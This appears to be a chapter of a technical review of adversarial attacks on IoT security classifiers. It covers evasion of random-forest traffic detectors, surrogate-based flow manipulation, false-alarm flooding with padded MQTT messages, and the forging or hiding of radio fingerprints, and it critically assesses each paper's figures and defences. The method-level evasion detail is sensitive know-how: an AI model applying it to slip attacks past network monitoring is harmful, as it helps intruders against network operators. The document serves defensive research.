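In the AdIoTack test network, the gateway counted each device's packets and bytes every minute in eight categories of traffic, such as address lookups, clock synchronisation and data sent to the internet. A random forest used these 16 counts as features to predict which of the nine devices had produced the traffic. Its score was the share of trees that voted for the winning device.

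When a device takes part in an attack, some of its features leave their usual range. Trees that test those features tend to vote for another device while the rest vote as before, so the score falls. The detector raises an alarm if the score for device $d$ drops below

$$T_d = \mu_d - \sigma_d$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of that device's scores in training. A Philips Hue light bulb had a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its threshold is 0.98. A LiFX bulb had 0.72 and 0.15, which gives 0.57. An attacker using the LiFX bulb can lose the votes of 43 trees in 100 without raising an alarm, but one using the Hue bulb can lose only two.

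The paper gives the random forest's false positive rate as 9 per cent in one place and 0.09 per cent in another. The gateway makes 12,960 checks a day on nine devices, so the first rate would mean about 1,170 false alarms a day and the second about 12. The higher rate seems more likely, because a threshold one standard deviation below the mean would reject about 16 per cent of normal scores if they followed a bell curve.

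### Searching the trees for gaps

AdIoTack hides reflection attacks, in which the attacker sends requests to a device with the target's address forged as the return address, so the device's replies go to the target. The device doesn't need to be infected. Pashamokhtari and colleagues used reflection attacks that abuse either SYN packets, which open a TCP connection, or SSDP, a protocol that devices use to find each other.

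The detector usually notices a plain attack of 1,000 packets a minute. AdIoTack therefore looks for extra traffic that wins back enough of the trees' votes. It needs a feature vector $x$ that meets three conditions:

$$\mathrm{pred}(x) = d, \qquad \mathrm{score}(x) \ge T_d, \qquad x_f \ge m_f \ \text{ for every } f \in F$$

The forest must still classify the device as $d$, with a score above the alarm threshold. $F$ is the set of features that the attack raises, and $m_f$ is the lowest value of feature $f$ at which the attack is worthwhile. FGSM and PGD limit how much the attacker may change a feature, but the last condition here sets a minimum, because a flood has to change the traffic substantially.

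The search goes through the trees one at a time. Suppose the attack requires feature A to exceed 1,000. In the first tree, one path to the right label requires A above 100 and B above 50. This is compatible with the attack, so the search adds "B above 50" to its list of conditions. In the second tree, the first path to that label requires A to be at most 50, which contradicts the list. The search rejects that path and finds another that requires C above 10 and B at most 60. Both trees will therefore give the right label to any traffic with A above 1,000, B from 51 to 60 and C above 10. The attacker can produce such traffic by adding packets that raise B and C.

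If a tree has no compatible path, the search skips it and continues without its vote. At the end, it runs one example from the region through the whole forest to check the score. It also rejects regions that no real packets could produce, such as ten packets totalling 100 bytes. One pass takes about two minutes.

Kantchelian and colleagues' method finds the smallest change that misleads an ensemble of trees. AdIoTack isn't guaranteed to, because it never reconsiders an earlier choice. Processing the trees in a different order often reveals new regions, so Pashamokhtari and colleagues repeated the search with up to 20 orders. They found no region for the Hue bulb under either kind of attack, but a more thorough search might have found one.

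Pashamokhtari and colleagues also tested different forests. Adding trees made almost no difference, but deeper trees left far fewer regions that an attack could exploit. As the maximum depth rose from 8 to 20 in steps of two, the number of regions for SSDP attacks fell from 37 to 33, 9, 4, 2, 1 and finally 0. A deeper tree tests more features before assigning each label, so an attack is less likely to meet all the conditions. The zero means only that this search found no regions, and some may still exist.

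Hiding the attacks took little extra traffic. The cover packets amounted to 2 per cent of the attack for SYN reflection and 14 per cent for SSDP reflection. These are presumably averages, because the paper's worked example for a Chromecast adds about 110 packets to 1,000 reflected ones.

### Thirty-five minutes on a live network

Unlike most of the attacks described so far, AdIoTack ran on a working network, and Pashamokhtari and colleagues believe it was the first adversarial attack on IoT devices to do so. The attacking program ran on a machine inside the network, where it could intercept the devices' traffic and send packets that appeared to come from them. Each minute, it counted the traffic the device had sent and received. Near the end of the minute, it chose the closest region it could still reach by adding traffic, since it couldn't take back packets the gateway had already counted.

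The main test used SYN reflection and lasted 35 minutes, with eight minutes of normal traffic, then 22 minutes of hidden attacks and five minutes of plain ones. The paper shows the results for a Belkin switch, a Chromecast and a Netatmo camera. The detector caught the plain attacks on all three devices. It caught only one hidden attack, on the Chromecast, when a brief network fault lost some of the cover packets.

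Pashamokhtari and colleagues put the chance of success at 95 per cent or more, which matches success in 21 of 22 minutes for the Chromecast. With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as 77 per cent if the minutes were independent.

The figure also excludes three of the nine devices, which the program couldn't attack. The Samsung camera's own traffic already exceeded a limit in every region the search found. For the Echo and the Hue bulb, the forged packets disrupted how the gateway determined where to deliver the device's traffic, and the program couldn't correct this.

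The 95 per cent figure also depends on the attacker knowing when each monitoring minute begins. Otherwise, some cover packets fall into a different minute from the attack they are meant to hide. For a Belkin motion sensor, success fell to 23 per cent when the attacker's timing was off by 30 seconds, but was 92 per cent at 45 seconds. Success for the Chromecast was almost unaffected. A gateway could exploit this weakness by varying the length of its monitoring periods unpredictably, though the paper doesn't test the idea.

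The attacker also needs full knowledge of the forest and an infected computer or phone inside the network. Pashamokhtari and colleagues chose these assumptions because they designed AdIoTack to help defenders find weaknesses in their own classifiers. They cite a McAfee report that some malware had evaded machine-learning defences by 2018, but that doesn't mean criminals can meet these conditions.

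An attacker who met them would still gain little from one household. In the Chromecast example, 1,000 reflected packets contain 74,000 bytes, about 5 per cent of what the office camera sends in a minute. Such floods do serious harm only when very many devices take part.

### Patching the trees without retraining

The gaps exist because the forest was trained to tell nine devices apart, not to separate normal traffic from attacks. Suppose a tree labels a device as a plug if it sends more than 100 packets. A device that sends a million packets gets the same label. The tree has no upper limit because no device in the training data sent that many.

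Pashamokhtari and colleagues close these gaps by adding a test at the end of a path:

$$x_f \le M_{d,f}$$

Here $M_{d,f}$ is the highest value of feature $f$ that device $d$ reached in the training data. If the traffic's value of $f$ exceeds $M_{d,f}$, the tree votes "malicious". The rest of the tree stays the same, so the operator doesn't need to retrain it or have examples of attacks.

An "essential" patch adds an upper limit to each feature for which a path sets only a lower one. This patch alone caught every hidden SSDP attack and 86 per cent of the largest SYN attacks. A path may also set no limit on a feature, so an "additional" patch adds the upper limit for a chosen feature to every path in every tree. Pashamokhtari and colleagues did this for the number of packets sent to the internet. The table gives the detection rates with both patches.

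| Attack packets per minute | Hidden SSDP attacks detected | Hidden SYN attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 100% | 63% |
| 200 to 700 | 100% | 75% |
| More than 700 | 100% | 100% |

The SYN attacks that still got through averaged 117 packets a minute, and the largest, through the Chromecast, had 636. To send the same total as before, an attacker would need roughly eight or nine times as many devices. Attacks within a device's normal range still go undetected, because the patch only acts on traffic above the maximum.

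Pashamokhtari and colleagues also reran their search on the patched forest, which is a fairer test than replaying old attacks. They found fewer regions for SYN attacks above 200 packets a minute and none above 600.

Once every path has the same limit on a feature, all the trees vote "malicious" as soon as a device exceeds it. The patch then works like a simple rule, such as "raise an alarm if the Echo sends more than four DNS packets a minute", which an operator could enforce without a forest. The patch is effective because the device's normal traffic varies so little. It would be nearly useless on a laptop, whose busiest minute might involve a large download.

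The limits depend on the training data, so the patched forest will raise false alarms if a firmware update makes a device send more than it ever did in training. In the test the patches left accuracy at 96 per cent, but the test data came from the weeks immediately after training.

### An attack from outside the network

Debicha and colleagues (March 2026) consider an attacker with much less access, who is outside the network and can't see or query the detector. The attacker gathers public information about the target, builds a similar network, records normal and malicious traffic on it, and trains a surrogate model on the recordings.

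The method, Distance to Target Center (D2TC), moves malicious traffic towards the average of normal traffic until the surrogate accepts it. It changes only a flow's duration and the numbers of packets and bytes sent. As the paper's algorithm describes it, attempt $t$ changes feature $f$ to

$$x'_f = \Pi\left(x_f + c\,t\,(b_f - x_f)\right)$$

where $b_f$ is the feature's average in normal traffic, $c$ is a small constant and $\Pi$ returns impossible values to the permitted range. For example, if an attack flow lasts 1 second, normal flows average 5 seconds and $c$ is 0.05, the first attempt lengthens the flow by 0.2 seconds and the second by 0.4. Each attempt tries all seven combinations of the three features, starting with one feature at a time, and the attacker gives up after ten attempts.

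Debicha and colleagues tested D2TC against four kinds of classifier on two public collections of IoT traffic, BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT. Before the attack, every classifier scored above 90 per cent on the usual measures. The attack cut XGBoost's detection rate for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood one target, from 100 to 14 per cent on BoT-IoT and from 96 to 38 per cent on ToN-IoT. The detection rate for backdoors, which give an intruder lasting access, fell from over 90 per cent to under 10 per cent for all four classifiers.

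Many flows passed as normal on the first attempt, and often a change in duration was enough. The average change was at most about 1.2 seconds, but even that can greatly slow a flood. A burst of 100 packets in a tenth of a second runs at 1,000 packets a second, and lengthening it by one second cuts the rate to about 91. Debicha and colleagues altered recorded flows and didn't check whether the slower attacks still harmed their targets.

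The test also gave the attacker a better surrogate than an outsider could expect to build. Debicha and colleagues split each dataset evenly between the attacker and the defender, so both halves came from the same laboratory network and contained the same attacks. A real attacker's replica of the network would differ from the target in its devices, firmware and users.

Their defence places a filter of 13 small classifiers in front of the detector. Each examines one feature of a flow and estimates whether someone has altered it. The filter combines these estimates by one of two rules, giving more weight to classifiers that caught more altered traffic in a trial. Bayesian fusion takes a weighted average of the probabilities, while Dempster–Shafer fusion combines them as separate pieces of evidence. The table shows how much altered attack traffic the system detected, averaged over four surrogates.

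| Defender's classifier | No filter | Filter with Bayesian fusion | Filter with Dempster–Shafer fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 70% | 74% |

Even with the filter, at least a quarter of the altered attacks got through on average. Debicha and colleagues say the improvement is often more than 20 per cent, which is true only in relative terms. It exceeds 20 percentage points in three of the 32 combinations of classifier, surrogate and fusion rule. A standard detector of adversarial examples did almost as well for every classifier except the decision tree.

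In one combination, the defence lowered the share of attacks caught. A decision tree caught 50 per cent of the attacks prepared on a random forest when there was no filter, but 39 per cent with Bayesian fusion. This is odd, because a filter that only removes suspicious traffic before it reaches an unchanged detector should never lower the total caught. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

Each small classifier uses only one feature, so none can detect that a flow's duration is unusual for its number of packets. The weighting also favours catching altered traffic without penalising false alarms, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the filter. The defence takes about 2.3 times as long as a single classifier, which Debicha and colleagues consider acceptable for real-time use.

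In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection in IoT Systems*, Qiu and colleagues reported a much higher success rate, averaging 94.31 per cent, against Kitsune, a detector that uses neural networks to learn what normal traffic looks like. They also had no knowledge of the model's internals, but they could query it and trained a copy on its outputs. They then calculated which packet attributes most affected the copy's output and altered those, changing fewer than one byte in 20,000.

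The two results aren't directly comparable because the detectors and datasets differ, but access to the target's outputs is a clear advantage and probably explains part of the gap. The byte count is also a poor measure of how much the traffic changed, since delaying a packet by a second changes none of its bytes.

### Harmless messages that raise alarms

An attacker can also make a detector flag harmless traffic. In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (January 2026), Ahsan and Liu show how to do this with MQTT, which many industrial sensors use to send readings to a central server. FPR stands for false positive rate, the share of harmless traffic that a detector flags.

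The attacker controls one sensor and knows nothing about the detector. The sensor keeps sending genuine readings in valid messages, but adds filler to each message. The filler changes the message's length and several values that depend on it. The server still accepts the messages, and an analyst who opened one would find nothing malicious.

Ahsan and Liu sent 83,016 such messages between two computers in a laboratory and gave the recorded traffic to four published neural-network detectors. All four had correctly classified every ordinary MQTT message of this kind in their original test data.

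| Detector | Padded messages flagged as attacks | Average confidence | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCNNBiLSTM | 80.19% | 98% | Malicious upload |
| CNN-LSTM-GRU | 100% | 65% | Password attack |
| SF-CNN-LSTM | 100% | 97% | Malicious upload |
| Hybrid CNN-LSTM | 100% | 95% | Vulnerability scan |

The detectors were trained on Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of industrial traffic. Its MQTT messages were very uniform, so the padded ones lay far from any normal example. This made them stand out despite the fact that none of the dataset's 14 attack types uses MQTT, which might have led the detectors to treat all MQTT traffic as safe. Message length was the feature that contributed most to DCNNBiLSTM's errors.

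However, the padded messages came from a different network than the training data, and Ahsan and Liu don't report how the detectors classified unpadded messages from that network. Some of the features, such as each packet's checksum and sequence number, may differ between networks for reasons unrelated to padding, so the change of network could account for some of the false alarms. The messages were also unencrypted, and encryption would alter the features that these detectors use.

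When Ahsan and Liu added a small number of padded messages to the training data, the retrained detectors classified such messages correctly, but retraining may have weakened detection of other attacks. In one retrained version of DCNNBiLSTM, detection of port scans, which probe a machine for open services, fell from 51 per cent to zero. Detection of attempts to inject commands into a database fell from 92 to 19 per cent, while detection of password attacks rose from 14 to 89 per cent. Overall accuracy fell by only one percentage point because most of the data is harmless traffic.

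SF-CNN-LSTM changed in much the same way. CNN-LSTM-GRU kept its accuracy, but when the padded messages used unfamiliar topic names (the labels MQTT uses to sort messages), it classified only 34.7 per cent of them correctly. The fourth detector's accuracy fell to about 52 per cent. Ahsan and Liu don't report a version retrained on the original data alone, so it is hard to say how much of this damage the padded messages caused.

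### What false alarms cost a monitoring team

Each alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a team that is already busy has little to spare. Ahsan and Liu simulate a team that needs 30 seconds per alert and can therefore handle 120 an hour. If alerts arrive at random and the team examines them in order, standard queueing theory gives the average wait as

$$W = \frac{s\,\rho}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $s$ is the time per alert and $\rho$ is the number of alerts arriving per hour divided by the number the team can handle. The wait rises slowly at first and then very steeply.

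| Alerts per hour | Average wait before an analyst looks |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| 110 | 2 minutes 45 seconds |
| 117 | 9 minutes 45 seconds |
| 119 | 30 minutes |
| 125 | No stable average, because the backlog keeps growing |

If a team can handle 120 alerts an hour and normally receives 100, an attacker who adds 17 false ones an hour makes each genuine alert wait almost eight times as long. With 25 extra, the backlog grows by five alerts an hour, so after a day 120 are waiting and a new one waits an hour. An intruder who needs half an hour to copy a company's files would finish before the team read the alert.

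The paper's own figures for these delays are harder to interpret. Ahsan and Liu report waits of 9.49 to 11.41 hours over one day, which they call "average" in one place and "cumulative" in another, and conclude that false alarms can delay investigations by up to two hours. The waits can't be averages, because the simulated team could handle more alerts than arrived, and at 117 alerts an hour the average wait would be about ten minutes. If they are totals for the day's roughly 2,800 alerts, even the longest is only about 15 seconds per alert.

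One compromised sensor could do more damage than the simulation suggests. At the lowest success rate, a sensor that sends one padded message a second would trigger about 2,900 alerts an hour, 24 times what the team can handle. Many alert systems would group these alerts into one, and an analyst who found only ordinary readings might then mute the sensor. Muting it would clear the queue but also let the attacker use the sensor for a real attack. Ahsan and Liu point out that the attacker can also raise false alarms from one device while another carries out the intrusion.

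Making alarms harder to trigger has a similar drawback. If the operator of the AdIoTack network lowered the score at which the Hue bulb counts as suspicious from 0.98 to 0.57, the bulb would raise fewer false alarms, but an attacker using it could lose the votes of 43 trees in 100, instead of two, without setting off an alarm. The patches that expose hidden floods also make it easier to cause false alarms. If the operator has patched every path for DNS packets, malware on the Echo can set off an alarm in any minute by sending a fifth DNS packet.

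## Attacks on radio fingerprints

A device that imitates another device's traffic still transmits with its own radio. Device Profiling, which Hou and colleagues proposed as a defence against disguised traffic, relies on this. But an attacker may be able to alter the radio signal too. A rogue device can distort its own signal, or a separate transmitter can add interference to a legitimate device's packets.

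### How a transmitter's flaws mark its signal

An I/Q sample corresponds to a point on a plane, and the point's distance from the centre is the signal's strength. Bluetooth and LoRa, a long-range radio system for low-power devices, keep this strength constant, so the points from a perfect transmitter would lie on a circle.

Real transmitters distort this circle. The oscillator generates the carrier wave. If it runs 10 parts per million fast, a LoRa device meant to transmit at 868.1 megahertz transmits about 8,700 hertz too high, and all the points rotate steadily. The mixer combines the I and Q signals with the carrier. If it strengthens one more than the other, the circle becomes an ellipse, and if some of the carrier leaks through, the centre shifts. The power amplifier strengthens the signal before it reaches the antenna, but near its maximum output it amplifies strong signals proportionally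 less than weak ones.

In *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui express the oscillator and mixer flaws in a formula for Bluetooth signals:

$$x[n] = \left(I[n] + jQ[n]\right)e^{j(2\pi f n T + \theta)}$$

$$I[n] = (1-a)\cos\left(\phi[n] - \tfrac{b}{2}\right) + I_0, \qquad Q[n] = (1+a)\sin\left(\phi[n] + \tfrac{b}{2}\right) + Q_0$$

Here $\phi[n]$ is the phase that carries the message at sample $n$, and $T$ is the time between samples. The oscillator contributes the frequency offset $f$ and the phase offset $\theta$. The mixer contributes the imbalances $a$ and $b$ and the shift of the centre, $(I_0, Q_0)$. With $a = 0.01$, the ellipse is about 2 per cent longer in one direction than the other. The receiver can still decode the message because each bit depends on whether the phase is rising or falling.

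The receiver's own oscillator and mixer also affect the measurement. If a device transmits 3,000 hertz too high and the gateway's oscillator runs 1,000 hertz high, the gateway measures an offset of 2,000 hertz. An eavesdropper whose receiver runs 500 hertz low measures 3,500 hertz for the same device. According to *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025), this difference between receivers is the main obstacle to copying a radio fingerprint.

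### From waveform to neural network

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of adversarial perturbations against these fingerprints. It used LoRa, whose packets open with several identical chirps (tones whose frequency rises steadily). With their settings, eight chirps last about 8 milliseconds. Every device sends the same chirps, so recordings differ only because of the hardware, the radio path and noise.

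The receiver finds the start of the packet, scales the signal to a standard power, corrects the frequency offset and extracts the chirps. It then computes a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. Walls and moving people also change these strengths, so Ma and colleagues use a version of the spectrogram that largely cancels the effect of the radio path. The neural network takes this image and scores each known device.

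To measure the strength of an attack, they use the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), which compares the perturbation's power $P_v$ with the signal's power $P_x$ in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_v}{P_x}$$

At −30 dB, the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power. Each further drop of 10 dB divides the power by ten, and a drop of 3 dB roughly halves it. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a perturbation at −30 dB has about 3 per cent of the signal's amplitude.

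### Attacks tailored to each packet

Ma and colleagues recorded 20 LoRa devices in two groups. Group 1 had five devices of each of two models, and group 2 had ten more of one of those models. The receiver was two metres away with a clear line of sight, so the signals were much cleaner than in most real deployments. The classifiers were a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a simpler relative of the LSTM. All three identified more than 92 per cent of packets correctly on each day tested.

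The first attacks used FGSM and PGD. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and computed a new perturbation for every packet. PGD at −30 dB reduced the CNN's accuracy from 97.6 to 5.2 per cent. Random noise of the same power barely affected accuracy, so the direction of the perturbation mattered far more than its size.

The paper also gives success rates of 87.2 per cent for FGSM and 96.2 per cent for PGD at −54 dB, a 250th of the power used in the −30 dB test. The PGD results conflict with the paper's report that success rises with power. The success rate counts every wrong answer, so the classifier's 5.2 per cent accuracy under PGD at −30 dB means a success rate of 94.8 per cent, slightly lower than at −54 dB.

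The group's earlier paper, *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), suggests that the −54 dB figure is a mistake. It reports that PGD succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time at −40 dB and reduced accuracy to 1.4 per cent at −35 dB. Its CNN was smaller, so the comparison is only approximate, but the later paper's result at −30 dB is safer to rely on.

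Targeted attacks took more power. The table shows how many packets the CNN assigned to device 7, the target in both studies.

| PSR | Perturbation's share of signal power | Assigned to device 7, 2025 study | Assigned to device 7, 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 dB | 1/1,000 | 21.3% | 36.1% |
| −25 dB | 1/316 | 71.6% | 93.2% |
| −5 dB | about 1/3 | 98.9% | – |

If a tenth of the test packets came from device 7 itself and the classifier still recognised them, the lowest figure overstates the attack's success, because only about 13 per cent of the other devices' packets passed as device 7 at −30 dB. Nearly all of them did at −5 dB, but the perturbation then had a third of the signal's power and was no longer subtle.

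Weak signals are easier to attack. In the 2023 study, PGD at −40 dB misled the GRU on 42.2 per cent of packets when the signal was 50 dB stronger than the background noise, and on 91.3 per cent when it was only 20 dB stronger. The noise was artificial, and at that strength it seldom caused errors by itself. An attacker might therefore succeed more often against a sensor at the edge of the network's range than against one beside the gateway.

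### One perturbation for every packet

FGSM and PGD are unsuited to a live attack because they need the packet before they can calculate its perturbation. By the time an attacker has recorded the chirps, converted them into a spectrogram and computed a gradient, the chirps are over. A universal adversarial perturbation avoids this problem because it is a single pattern $v$ that misleads the classifier on most inputs:

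$$\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x_m + v) \neq f(x_m)\ \text{ for most packets } x_m$$

The attacker prepares $v$ in advance from a collection of recorded packets. The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and adds $v$ to the first packet. If the surrogate model's prediction doesn't change, the DeepFool method finds a small extra change that moves the packet across the nearest boundary between two devices. The algorithm adds this change to $v$, keeps $v$ within the size limit $\varepsilon$ and goes on to the next packet. It repeats the process over the collection until $v$ changes the surrogate's prediction on enough packets or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

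A single perturbation for all packets succeeds less often at the same power than a separate one for each. With full knowledge of the classifier and a PSR of −40 dB, the universal perturbation succeeded about 80 per cent of the time against the LSTM and 60 per cent against the GRU, while the per-packet attacks, FGSM and PGD, succeeded close to 100 per cent of the time against both. The CNN was much harder to mislead, and a success rate of 83.8 per cent required a PSR of −16 dB, roughly 250 times the power that achieved a similar rate against the LSTM.

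The attack's success rate levelled off at 90 per cent, however much power the attacker used. A strong universal perturbation makes every packet look as if it came from the same device, so the classifier still correctly identifies that device's own packets, which are a tenth of the total. The attack would prevent the other nine devices from being recognised. It would also let a rogue device pass as the tenth, but the attacker can't choose which device that is with this algorithm.

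### What the attacker needs to know

Ma and colleagues then removed the attacker's advantages one at a time. To test transfer, they made perturbations on six networks, two versions of each type, and tried them on all six. The table gives the range of success rates when the attacker's network was not the one under attack.

| Attacker's network | Attack on a CNN | Attack on an LSTM | Attack on a GRU |
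|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 52–57% | 80–86% | 65–75% |
| LSTM | 49–79% | 90% | 87–90% |
| GRU | 73–87% | 90% | 90% |

They attribute the differences to how similar the networks are. This explanation fits the LSTM and GRU, which are closely related, but perturbations made on one CNN were less effective against the other CNN than against any LSTM or GRU. The network under attack seems to matter at least as much as how similar it is to the surrogate.

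A perturbation based on recordings from late summer 2022 worked about as well on packets from late December and early January, so an attacker would not need to update it often. The attack also worked on devices the attacker had never recorded. Perturbations made using group 1 and a different network misled the GRU on more than 75 per cent of group 2's packets at −25 dB.

A live attacker must also detect a packet before interfering with it. Ma and colleagues modelled this by leaving the first two chirps unaltered and adding a delay of up to 1 millisecond, so the perturbation covered 63 to 75 per cent of the eight chirps. The attack needed more power to compensate for the uncovered portion, but it still worked better than an unsynchronised perturbation.

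The final test combined all of these handicaps. A perturbation made with a GRU on group 1, at a 63rd of the signal's power (−18 dB), misled a CNN on 81.7 per cent of group 2's packets (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5 per cent). Random noise of the same power caused errors only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

Ma and colleagues somewhat understate the attacker's prior knowledge of the target in this attack, which they describe as almost none. The attacker knew the protocol and how the receiver prepared its spectrograms, and half of the attacker's devices were the same model as the target's. The attacker's recordings also appear to come from the same receiver as the target's, which removes the main obstacle to copying a fingerprint.

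### A perturbation that never became a radio signal

In all of these tests, Ma and colleagues added the perturbation to the spectrogram at the classifier's input and never transmitted it. They acknowledge this and present it as the worst case for the defender. The decibel figures therefore measure changes to an image, not the transmitter power an attacker would need.

A real attacker controls only a waveform, which reaches the gateway combined with the device's signal. The gateway scales the combined signal, corrects its frequency and converts it into a spectrogram, so the result is not simply the device's spectrogram plus the attacker's. As with packets, the attacker has to solve an inverse problem by finding a waveform that produces the right spectrogram after this processing. Such a waveform may not exist, and if it does, the radio path to the gateway will change its strength and phase.

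The 81.7 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that this kind of classifier has shared weak points that persist across devices and months, but much weaker evidence that someone with a transmitter nearby could exploit them.

### Ordinary recordings that passed as genuine

A radio classifier can also fail without any carefully designed perturbation. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) used six software-defined radios of the same model. Four were legitimate transmitters, one was the access point, and the attacker's radio was about 2 metres from the access point. They exchanged Wi-Fi-style signals in a laboratory with no direct line of sight. A CNN learned to identify the four transmitters from raw I/Q samples, with a training accuracy of 99.95 per cent.

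The attacker recorded the transmitters while the access point was collecting its training data. The researchers gave these recordings to the classifier and counted 95.96 per cent of them as successful impersonations. Most experts had expected replay to work badly, because the attacker's equipment adds its own flaws to the fingerprint.

The classifier had only four labels and no way to reject a signal, so it would have accepted any input as one of the four devices. The 95.96 per cent figure therefore probably measures how consistently it gave each transmitter's recordings one particular label. The paper describes testing the classifier directly on the attacker's recordings, but does not clearly say that the attacker retransmitted them. A full replay would add a second radio path and the flaws of the attacker's transmitter.

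The cause was domain shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. When the access point ran its own classifier two hours later with the transmitters in new positions, the classifier labelled device 4 as device 3 in 98.71 per cent of cases. The errors were consistent, which an attacker can exploit because a signal that gets the wrong label once will probably get the same one again.

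The researchers checked whether similar radio paths could explain the errors. The correlation between the paths was well below 0.5, so they concluded that the CNN had not separated the hardware's traits from the rest of the signal. In a second experiment, all four transmitters repeated one fixed frame, and the classifier stayed accurate when the time and place changed. But it had apparently also learned the frame's pattern and the typical reflections around the access point, which every signal in that room shares.

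To test this explanation, the attacker sent frames from a sixth radio, without copying anyone's fingerprint. The table shows which device the classifier chose.

| Frames sent by the attacker | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 | Device 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same frame as in training | 1.86% | 0% | 0.09% | 98.06% |
| Random frames | 13.8% | 0.49% | 48.03% | 37.68% |

The classifier consistently identified the attacker as device 4 when it sent the familiar frame, but split its random frames mainly between two labels. This suggests that the classifier relied partly on the frame's pattern. However, the test used only one attacking radio, and its hardware may have happened to resemble device 4's.

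### Why a confidence threshold did not help

An obvious remedy is to reject any signal whose highest score is below a threshold. Kotak and Elovici's payload classifier handled unknown devices well this way. In the replay study, however, a threshold of 0.95 rejected only 21.19 per cent of the attacker's signals for one kind of frame and 5.13 per cent for the other. (The text and the table disagree about which rate belongs to which kind.)

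The reason lies in how the network calculates its scores. It first gives each device $i$ a raw value $z_i$, and the softmax function then turns these into shares of a total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If an unknown radio gets raw values of 8, 2, 1 and 1, the first device's score is 0.996, far above the threshold. The score shows only that the signal resembles the first device more than the other three. An unknown radio's signal can easily do so, especially if the network is responding to the room or the frame. The study therefore recommends using signal processing to isolate the hardware's traits before the data reaches the neural network.

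### Forging a fingerprint over the air

In July 2026, Albousayri and Hamdaoui published an attack that went beyond recording and replaying signals. They transmitted it by radio, targeting 31 identical Bluetooth boards. The attacker had a separate receiver and no access to the gateway's receiver or classifier.

The attack begins by estimating eight flaws from a recording of the victim's signal. Six are the quantities in the formula above, and two describe how the transmitter shapes its changes of frequency. The true values are unknown, so a neural network learns to estimate them without labels. It outputs eight numbers, a fixed program uses them to rebuild the recorded signal, and training reduces the difference between the rebuilt signal and the original. The attacker can then apply the victim's flaws to any message, whereas a replay can only repeat a recorded one. An optional last step refines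 the signal with PGD on a surrogate model.

When the researchers fed the forged signals directly to the classifier, more than 97 per cent passed as the chosen victim in a network of 12 devices. In the full network of 31, where random guessing would succeed 3 per cent of the time, the rate fell to about 40 to 50 per cent because some devices have similar flaws and the classifier confuses them.

PGD alone did much worse. With a limit of 0.05 on the change to each sample, it did barely better than guessing, even with full access to the classifier. Raising the limit to 0.25 increased the success rate to about 63 per cent, but the receiver then got 14.63 per cent of the bits wrong, so the impostor could hardly communicate. The attack from *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack* also failed when the researchers rebuilt it and took away its access to the target. Studies that report only success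 rates can miss bit errors, which matter because a rogue device usually needs the network to decode its messages.

In the transmission tests, the attacker's radio was 1.5 to 7 metres from the gateway, in one case behind a metal reflector. The extra hardware shifted the frequency by about 870 hertz. Correcting for this and for smaller distortions raised success by up to 20 per cent, close to its level without transmission, though success fell as the signal weakened. Part of the distortion comes from the gateway's receiver, so an attacker without access to that receiver might correct it less accurately.

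How easily a classifier was fooled depended heavily on its input. Classifiers that used raw I/Q samples were among the easiest to fool. The hardest to fool used the phase derivative, which is the change in phase from one sample to the next. They were also the most accurate without an attack when the location or radio channel changed, so a network operator would not sacrifice accuracy by choosing this input.

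### Hiding a fingerprint

Radio fingerprints can identify a phone or a wearable sensor even if it changes its MAC address, so a stranger with a receiver could use them to follow its owner.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Radio Frequency Fingerprints via Active Adversarial Perturbation*, changed the pilot signals of five 4G transmitters. Pilots are fixed patterns that a receiver uses to measure the radio path. The device adds an FGSM perturbation to its own pilots before sending them, so synchronisation is not a problem. Altering a tenth of the pilot elements could be enough to hide the device, and the receiver recorded no faulty blocks of data. The strongest perturbation in these tests was a quarter of the level at which the connection began to suffer. The method requires the eavesdropper's classifier or a good substitute. The five transmitters also came from two product lines,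 which makes them easier to tell apart than identical devices.

In *HidePrint*, Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2024) added plain random noise to the signals of ten transmitters of the same model. The noise had less than a thousandth of the signal's power and reduced the signal-to-noise ratio by only 0.1 dB. In over-the-air tests, identification accuracy fell from 96 to 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

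Ma and colleagues found that random noise of similar strength did almost nothing to their LoRa classifiers. The HidePrint classifier uses a very different input, an image of how 100,000 I/Q points scatter around their ideal position, and random noise changes that scatter directly. A perturbation's power is therefore a poor predictor of its effect unless one also knows what the classifier measures.

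An eavesdropper can respond by training on noisy signals. Identification accuracy over a cable recovered to 66 per cent when the training data included labelled examples of every noise level. If errors were independent, a majority vote over three observations would be right 73 per cent of the time.

Oligeri and Sciancalepore also propose a way for chosen receivers to identify the device despite the noise. The device changes its noise level in each time slot according to a secret it shares with these receivers, which then select a classifier trained for that level. In simulations, they identified the device 96 per cent of the time. But a device that can store a key and compute the necessary hash could prove its identity with ordinary cryptography.

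The same methods can also help people with worse motives avoid detection. *AirCatch* (2026) describes how to detect hidden Bluetooth trackers by their frequency offset, but notes that a tracker which randomises its offset may escape.

### Defences and their limits

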